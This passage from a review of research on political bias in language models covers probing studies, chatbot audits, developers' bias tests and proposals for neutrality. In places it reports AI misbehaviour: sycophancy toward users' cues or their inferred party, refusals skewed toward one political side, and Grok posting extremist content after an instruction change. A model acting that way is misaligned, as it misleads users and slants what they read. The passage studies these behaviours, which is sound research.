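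Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026) then compared the base and post-trained versions on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday life. The base model's scores along the partisan direction ran from −0.50 to 1.25, and the post-trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide. The base model's text favored different sides on different issues. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege" but predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model described the abortion debate as complex and outlined the arguments for and against.

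Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each list of numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features", in this case 64 of 32,768. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam identified five features with clear partisan content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. Some of these were active in the base model on a few of the 84 sentences, but none was active in the post-trained model on any sentence.

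The post-trained model can still represent partisan content, since Tam found the partisan features in it while it processed tweets. Artificially adding single features made the base model's text more partisan but barely affected the post-trained model's. Tam concludes that post-training severed the link between partisan representations and the model's output. That conclusion is too strong, because pushing the same post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did change its positions. The single features may just have been too weak, since they moved the partisan score at most about an eighth as much as the whole direction did.

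A more basic problem with comparing the two versions' scores is that Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model, and the same direction may not mean the same thing in the base model. Tam acknowledges that the base model would need its own probe before its scores could be read as partisan positions. Even the post-trained model's scores are imperfect. They average 0.17, higher than the 0.08 average for Republican tweets, although the model's answers were balanced. Tam traces part of this to a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republican tweets. The post-trained model's narrower range of scores may therefore reflect a more uniform style as well as more neutral politics. Consistent with this, the post-trained model used only 244 different features across all the sentences, compared with the base model's 706.

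In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch by training probes on the base models' own activity. They studied misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, in five pairs of models. Four of the base models switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. To test whether those four represented the cues internally without acting on them, they used base-model activity to predict which questions would mislead the post-trained version. The cues improved these predictions only slightly, though more for a user's suggestion than for the other cues. This suggests that this kind of sycophancy comes mainly from post-training, with a trace already present after pretraining.

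Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model followed the cues even more often than its assistant did. This may be because its developers used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. If so, the base model in a before-and-after comparison already reflects some effects of earlier models' post-training.

### Whether the test creates the left lean

Tam's post-trained Llama gave balanced answers, while most earlier studies found that chatbots lean left. Tam suggests the lean may be an artifact of forced-choice tests. A model that has to agree or disagree that corporations should be regulated more can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides, and the option it chooses instead may just happen to count as progressive on the test.

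The first half of this argument is well supported. Röttger and colleagues found that chatbots often present both sides when they aren't forced to choose. Post-trained models also choose a neutral option more often than base models when one is offered. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, found that the share of neutral answers rose after post-training from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama, and from 5% to 16% for Qwen. A forced-choice score therefore exaggerates how often a user would see the model take a side.

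But forcing a choice doesn't explain why the choices lean left. Aldahoul and colleagues used the same method to force choices from base and post-trained models, and the post-trained models were further left. The lean also appears in free text. The 18 post-trained models that Potter and colleagues tested refused questions about the harms of Biden's policies about twice as often (36%) as the same questions about Trump's (17%). Tam's evidence of balance comes from one small model, and a list of arguments for and against can still favor one side through what it includes.

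The choice of questions also affects the results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote in 48 Swiss referendums, and most agreed more often with parties of the center and center-right than with the Social Democrats or Greens. These results also need careful interpretation, because Grok voted yes only three times, which the researchers interpret as an aversion to change rather than an ideology.

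### Where in training skew enters

Studies disagree about where skew originates partly because they examine different kinds of skew. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The researchers swapped instruction data between base models and found that the biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Social stereotypes can be just as stable late in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model scored 0.591 on a stereotype test after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 at the end of reinforcement learning. Political stances are easier to change, as Bhatia and colleagues showed with SFT.

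The content of the training data appears to matter more than the training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Olmo 3 models after each post-training stage. In the chat version, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply at DPO. The preference never appeared in the reasoning version, which went through the same stages. The chat version's DPO pairs compared replies to users, while the reasoning version's compared solutions to reasoning tasks.

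These findings fit a simple account in which a training stage changes a model's answers on a subject if its data bears on that subject, and otherwise leaves earlier leanings mostly in place. SFT data contains many answers to political questions but probably few that would correct a cognitive bias. The account is incomplete because preferences can also pass through unrelated data, and Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model can carry leanings from its own pretraining into RLHF.

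Another part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure opinions. Ceron and colleagues found that the opinions of Olmo 3's base model closely tracked those in its pretraining text, which seems to contradict studies that attribute models' opinions to post-training. But they measured a correlation across eight issues, which wouldn't change if the model moved the same distance to the left on every issue. So pretraining could determine which issues a model is most progressive on, while post-training determines how far left it is overall and how often it takes a side.

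Before-and-after comparisons also show when a leaning becomes visible, which may not be when the model acquired it. In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese news, Llama models that differed only in their pretraining text received identical post-training and still differed in how favorable they were to China's government. Rozado had raised this possibility, and it means that a neutral base model doesn't rule out its training text as the source of a later leaning. The result is consistent with Qwen's shift, since post-training can also add a preference.

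Some of the remaining differences come from the models themselves. Small base models often look neutral where large ones show a political leaning, and some "base" models were already trained on text written by AI assistants. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could pretrain copies of a model on text with different political leanings, post-train each copy in several ways, and classify its free-text answers after every stage.

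## Audits of chatbots in use

A chatbot is a language model combined with hidden instructions and, usually, web search and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. Audits test these products, or the models inside them, with the kinds of requests people make. An audit comes closer than a survey to measuring what users read, but it can't show where in training an opinion arose. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites polls in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

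### Ordinary readers as judges

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated how slanted the answers seemed.

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but Democrats saw it too, so partisan suspicion can't fully explain the result. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models came second, even though the company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes its Grok chatbot as an alternative to "woke" AI. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

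In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported a later round of ratings that covered models released by late summer 2025. This time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable lean.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because an execution allows no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model, instructed to be neutral, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

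In this design, readers judge slant by their own sense of what is neutral, and Hall accepts that a factually correct answer can strike people as slanted. The researchers limited this problem by choosing mostly questions that depend on values. But readers in another country, or in the same country ten years later, might still rate the same answers differently.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers saw them as unslanted. This is some evidence against the idea that raters teach models partisan opinions by rewarding their own side. The evidence is limited, though, because people asked about slant may value neutrality more than crowdworkers who are just picking the better of two replies.

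### Counting one-sided answers

In mid-2026, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
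|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Grok gave more exclusively right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Arya's result is the most surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles.

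Most of these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by one question, and only the large differences in the table mean much.

The *Post*'s standard is an even balance between the sides. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so their answers were both one-sided and at odds with majority opinion. The Decoder objects that on other questions the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and that arguing for it would make a model worse, not fairer. Gemini, for example, was the only model to offer an argument in favor of the United States conquering new territory by force, and it earned its balanced score partly through answers like that.

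### Writing tasks before a Swedish election

Users often ask a chatbot to write something rather than to give its opinion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on such requests before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took most of their 107 policy proposals from popular voting advice websites and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a letter or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total.

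Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from arguing only for the proposal to arguing only against it, and a sixth for refusals. The researchers had not finished checking its labels against human judgment when they published. They scored the five categories from +2 (entirely in favor) to −2 (entirely against) and took a model's average score over the tasks as its position on the proposal. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

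Given the neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok, which both more often argued only in favor. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the proposals. Grok's positions differed most from those of the other models, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
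|---|---|---|
| Require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offenses | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The right-hand column is odd because, on average, the other five models wrote in favor of both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals. The prompts may explain this. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favors one side. Much of the support the study recorded may therefore be compliance with the request.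 Grok's results are harder to explain this way, because it moved in the conservative direction whether that meant supporting or opposing the proposal.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions they coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was almost equally close to the center-right Moderates. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

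The distances are hard to interpret politically because they depend on the strength of a party's positions as well as their direction. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 on each, and its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's positions, which must be between 1 and 2. All the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats may have come out closest partly because they took milder positions than their rivals.

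The models wrote in favor of the proposal 83% to 93% of the time when the prompt called it good, and against it 97% to 99% of the time when the prompt called it bad. The models' default stance therefore matters little for users who already know what they want to argue.

### Testing inside people's own accounts

Researchers usually audit models through an API, the interface that developers provide for software. These audits are cheap and repeatable, but they leave out much of the consumer product. The Princeton team instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races and sent political questions through the users' own accounts in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections.

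A browser extension submitted each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The team withheld the memory setting from both models.

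The repeated questions are important because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance even with memory off, and memory has an effect only if turning it on changes them by more than that. Turning memory on changed answers by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance did, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

These effects are small, and the team calls its analysis preliminary. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what answers emphasized rather than from their tone or sources. The result resembles sycophancy, except that users didn't have to state an opinion in the conversation, because ChatGPT could infer one from what it remembered.

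Memory makes it harder to assign a chatbot a single slant. If it shifts the answers Democrats get one way and the answers Republicans get the other, the average over all users can stay the same even though the two groups get different answers.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version includes the complaint that "our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

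A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The older models had bias scores of 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted prompts showed little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The most common faults were stating personal opinions, covering issues one-sidedly and amplifying the user's view.

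OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. This estimate covers all answers, including recipes and code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in ten was biased. OpenAI does not report the rate for political answers alone.

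Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political sides alike. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair makes the same request from opposing perspectives, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first is even-handedness, meaning that both answers in a pair have similar depth, engagement and evidence. The other two are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

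Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. The models treated the sides alike much more often than they acknowledged the other side, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison between companies isn't quite fair. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change the score.

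Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes Anthropic's safety testing of the model, reports performance similar to earlier models on prompts about bias. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones.

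Hall objects to both tests because the companies let their own models decide what counts as biased. A grader trained on similar text and ratings may fail to detect a leaning it shares with the model being tested. In Free Systems, he adds that models' judgments of slant often differ from those of the American public, and that people have little reason to trust a company that evaluates its own models.

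Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the grading is consistent and that Claude wasn't simply favoring Anthropic's models. But two models with the same blind spot would also agree, so the check doesn't address Hall's main point.

The graders' remaining disagreements were partly about what fairness requires. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked some pairs as uneven because one answer was clearer or more persuasive, even though both were helpful. GPT-5 seems to have given less weight to those differences.

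### How an even-handed model can still lean

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on even-handedness, and its successor, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the *Washington Post*. Grok 4 scored 96% a few months after Americans rated a Grok model as the most left-leaning on the market. The tests measure different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

Suppose a model writes equally thorough essays for and against reducing immigration when users request them, but answers "no" every time a user asks whether immigration should be reduced. The pair of essays would score 100% for even-handedness, while a forced-choice test would record a completely one-sided opinion.

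Paired prompts mostly test how well a model serves people who have already chosen a side, while forced-choice questions test which side the model picks when the user hasn't specified one. Training can improve the essays a model writes for each side without affecting its forced choices. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 26 models clustered in the libertarian left on political questionnaires, while the leading developers were reporting high scores for even-handedness.

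The *Post*'s result is more troubling for developers because a forced choice can't fully explain the one-sided answers. Gemini nearly always presented both sides, so the format evidently allowed it. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives is closer to what the *Post* counted, and Claude scored far lower on it than on even-handedness.

A model could decline to take a side on every direct question and still write weaker essays for conservatives than for liberals. Both a forced-choice survey and a count of one-sided answers to neutral questions would miss this.

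### Do models share their makers' views?

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*), Buyl and colleagues looked for patterns by country and company. They asked a range of models to describe thousands of politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured how favorable each description was. This method avoids asking for opinions directly and lets researchers compare descriptions of the same people across models and languages.

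Models from different parts of the world favored different kinds of people, and so did the same model in different languages. Among American models, the differences between companies partly matched how progressive each company's model was reputed to be. The pattern fits the paper's title, but "reflect" could refer to several causes. A company in one country may train on more text in its own language, hire local raters, follow local law, or choose a political position for its model. Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and post-trained models is better suited to separating these causes, but its evidence was strong for only one of the Chinese models.

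Grok is the clearest case of a model whose opinions resemble one person's. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, points out in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. She adds that the texts Grok wrote contained more of those values. The *Washington Post* found the same resemblance on trans rights, a subject the Swedish study also covered. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on it, as Musk does in public, but leaned left on many other topics.

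The two audits tested Grok 4.3 in different languages and with different tasks, so its conservatism on gender is unlikely to result from the wording of the prompts. The Decoder infers that somebody at xAI intervened on particular topics. That would explain why the model's leaning varies so much by topic, but neither audit had the access to the training process needed to confirm it.

### What an audit cannot trace to training

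A chatbot's opinions can change quickly without retraining, as two incidents involving Grok showed in 2025. In May, its account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the account's system prompt. In July, the account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update, separate from the underlying language model, that told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The Decoder puts more of the blame on xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and on users who provoked the chatbot.

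If xAI's explanation is right, an audit on certain days in July would have found a chatbot expressing extremist views, even though its weights were the same as the week before. The weights still mattered, because another model might have responded less drastically to the same instructions. But the audit could not have shown how much of the behavior came from training and how much from a few lines of instructions.

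Web search also influences chatbots' answers, and it complicates tests for Russian propaganda in them. OpenAI left search out of its test because separate systems choose the sources. But search is often on during elections. In Anthropic's tests with questions about the US midterms, its two models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

Memory is the third influence. Even with memory turned off, a chatbot can often access the user's full name and approximate location, according to CITP Blog.

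Audits through an API remove most of these influences, so they are better evidence about training but worse evidence about what people read. The Swedish study, for example, sent each prompt with no earlier conversation, so Grok's distinctive answers there probably come from its weights, unless xAI also adds hidden instructions to API requests. Those answers could still stem from pretraining, example answers or rewards. The researchers also warn that some of the model names they used, such as "GPT Chat Latest", can later point to a different version, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

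Auditors learn more by comparing a product's answers with a component switched on and off, as the Princeton team did with memory. Outsiders can't remove a consumer product's system prompt, but they can ask the same model the same questions through the API and compare the answers.

### Why the audits disagree

American readers in 2025 saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, and the models were the most one-sided in the *Washington Post*'s 2026 test. Yet they were the most balanced in the Swedish study, which ran within weeks of the *Post*'s. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to the American readers but were the second most one-sided in the *Post*'s test. Some of these differences arise because companies release new models every few months. GPT-5.5 and the version of GPT in the Swedish study may have behaved differently.

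The country matters because the political center differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similarly designed American study in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left, with higher taxes and more generous welfare. The same statement in support of public health insurance is therefore partisan in the United States but a consensus view in Sweden.

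The task may matter even more. Researchers in Denmark asked chatbots to take positions on statements from tests that match voters with candidates, and concluded that the chatbots were biased and unsuitable for political advice, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The Swedish team took its proposals from similar websites but asked for texts instead of positions, and found no clear preference for a party. Because Sweden and Denmark are politically similar, the difference in results more likely comes from the task than from the country.

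Graders also introduce errors. Every recent audit except the survey of American readers either relied at least partly on models to judge the answers or describes no human rating of each one. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognize only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning would exaggerate a chatbot's lean to the left, while one that leans left itself would understate it. Comparing a sample of the grades with the judgments of people from several parties would show which error is more common.

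Much of the disagreement would remain even with perfect graders, because the audits define bias differently. American readers judged how an answer came across, the *Post* counted missing arguments, and the Swedish team measured distance from actual parties. OpenAI penalizes a model for volunteering an opinion, whichever side it takes, and Anthropic penalizes it for serving one side better than the other. A chatbot that answered every political question with two well-argued paragraphs, one for each side, would do well on nearly all of these tests. It would also give equal space to a vaccine claim that the evidence contradicts, which would not reliably count as a fault under any of the five definitions.

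## Methods for reducing skew

Skew is measured against a reference point, so reducing it requires choosing a target. Developers, members of the public and the US government have all set targets, and the methods for reaching them range from new training data to a few lines of instructions.

### Four possible targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. In distributional pluralism, the model matches a population's distribution of views, and in steerable pluralism, it adapts to a perspective that someone specifies. A model can also decline to take sides.

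| Target | Example answer to "Should immigration be reduced?" |
|---|---|
| Decline to take sides | "I don't take positions on political questions." |
| Present the range of views | "Some people want a reduction to ease pressure on housing and wages. Others prefer the present level, or want more workers and more room for refugees." |
| Match the US public | "Yes" in 29% of answers, "keep it as it is" in 35%, "no, increase it" in 31% (the shares in Gallup's 2026 poll) |
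| Adapt to a stated perspective | To a user who asks for the case a supporter would make: "Yes. A lower level would give housing and schools time to catch up." |

Declining to answer is easy to understand and treats the sides alike, but the user learns nothing. It can also introduce bias if the model declines more often on one side, as Potter and colleagues found with questions about the harms of Biden's and Trump's policies. A softer form of declining is to answer a related question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies with the current share, the user may take the figure as a recommendation.

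Presenting the range of views requires a list of the reasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and keeping the views that have a minimum level of support. Model responses that present the full range tend to be long, and a reader may struggle to take in every view.

A model that matches a population's opinions does so only on average over many answers, so a user who asks once still gets a one-sided answer. Sorensen and colleagues see matching a population as most useful for simulating it, for instance to test a survey before giving it to people. For a general chatbot, it isn't obvious which population to match, and the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

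Adapting to a perspective gives users control, but someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as "conservative" can produce stereotypes. Adapting also conflicts with another standard that Fisher and colleagues describe, that a model should give everyone the same answer regardless of what it knows about them. In the Princeton experiment, ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party. This violates the same-answer standard, but it is arguably a small success if answers should suit the user, although these users had not asked for it.

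### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. A moderate position on immigration is still a position, and people on both the left and the right can reject it. Silence tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Even giving opposing views equal respect depends on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares.

Neutrality is also hard to verify, whether it means having no effect on the balance of opinion or having neutral intentions. Nobody can predict how an answer will affect its readers, or observe a developer's real intentions. Models' answers to the same question also vary, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

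Fisher and colleagues reply by citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they therefore look for ways to approximate it. For example, an essay with three good arguments for reducing immigration and three against is closer to neutral than one with six against, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. Neutrality is also less difficult to verify than it sounds, since researchers can compare the answers themselves, as they do in tests with paired prompts, without knowing the answers' consequences or the developer's intentions.

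People also disagree about whether neutrality is desirable. It lets users make up their own minds, and it is a reasonable policy for a developer who can't be sure which view is right. Fisher and colleagues note, as arguments against it, that companies have a right to free speech and that many people prefer a model that shares their views. That preference is a weak reason to give up on neutrality, because it also rewards sycophancy. Their more serious objection is that the quality of information may differ between political sides, so equal treatment would require a model to include worse information.

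### When the evidence favors one side

Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this with two definitions. A *correct* answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the support of a significant part of the population. A model should present the range of reasonable answers.

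If a view counts as reasonable because it has either supporting evidence or significant public support, false beliefs can qualify. For example, if a fifth of a population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the belief has significant support but contradicts the evidence. Including it creates false balance, which misleads readers about how much doubt there is. Sorensen and colleagues let developers further restrict what counts as reasonable, and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. They add that the models of early 2024 were bad at this.

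On questions that combine facts and values, a model can report the evidence on the factual part and the range of views on the rest. Similarly, under Anthropic's published rules, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and give multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI likewise treats one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist.

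Both rules leave the developer to decide which questions have a consensus answer, and that decision can itself be skewed. A company whose staff mostly share one view of immigration might regard a disputed question as settled, then train its model to present one side as fact.

### Developers' rules and public input

Anthropic's rules combine two of the targets in the table. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer political opinions. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in words their supporters would recognize as their own. These rules cover Anthropic's own platforms; businesses that build on Claude can set it to reflect their perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI has much the same target for ChatGPT, which should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI wrote ideal answers to illustrate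 its standard, but its automated grader did not give even those a perfect score.

Companies wrote these rules themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested having the public write them instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles (the "constitution"). These judgments replace some of the human raters' choices used in RLHF.

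The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region except that it excluded people who had never come across generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers kept 275 proposals after removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant ones.

An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked the statements by a score that rewards agreement in both groups:

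group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement. About 77% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would have just missed it.

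*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The score protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but a smaller minority can be outvoted within one of the two groups. A rule that 10% of each group strongly opposed could still score 0.81. The method also favors rules that few people dispute, so it helps little with questions that divide the public.

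About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including disability. The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful.

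The two models did not differ measurably in how far they leaned toward liberals or conservatives on the OpinionQA questions, but the public's model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it refused to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the rules about impartiality. In this experiment, asking a model to be unbiased seems to have made it give fewer political opinions without moving it toward the center.

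The same rules led the model to answer factual questions more fully. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists are sure the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. Requiring objectivity can therefore reduce false balance on factual questions and increase refusals on political ones. However, the researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles, and the moon landing question is one of the prompts they wrote to bring out differences.

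### The US government's requirements

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

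The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal purchasing. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The Department of Energy (2026) covered the requirements in a May letter on its purchasing.

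Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model (usually with a summary of its training and test scores), user guides, and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for more, such as the system prompt, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, or a list of changes made to comply with another country's regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the director extends it.

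Vought's memo doesn't specify a neutrality test or a minimum score, so agencies have to rely largely on what vendors disclose. The word "intentionally" also limits the order's ban on encoding judgments. Much of a model's leaning can come from web text or earlier models' answers without anyone having chosen it, and the ban would not clearly cover that. A developer who trains a model to counteract such a leaning is acting intentionally, but whether the result is neutral or ideological depends on the reference point, which the order does not define.

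### Fine-tuning on balanced answers

The most direct way to reach a target is to fine-tune a model on answers that already meet it. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, but it also made the model less helpful, because the model learned that neutrality largely from refusals.

Training data can be balanced in two ways, which lead to different models. A developer who wants a model's answers to match a divided population can train it on an equal number of answers from each side. Liu and colleagues restored an even split this way with SFT, though not with DPO, and the opinions in their training data had a weaker influence on questions the data did not cover. A model trained like this may still take a side in every answer, though not always the same side. A developer who wants the model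 to present the range of views can instead train it on answers that each present both sides, which teaches it to do so in a single reply.

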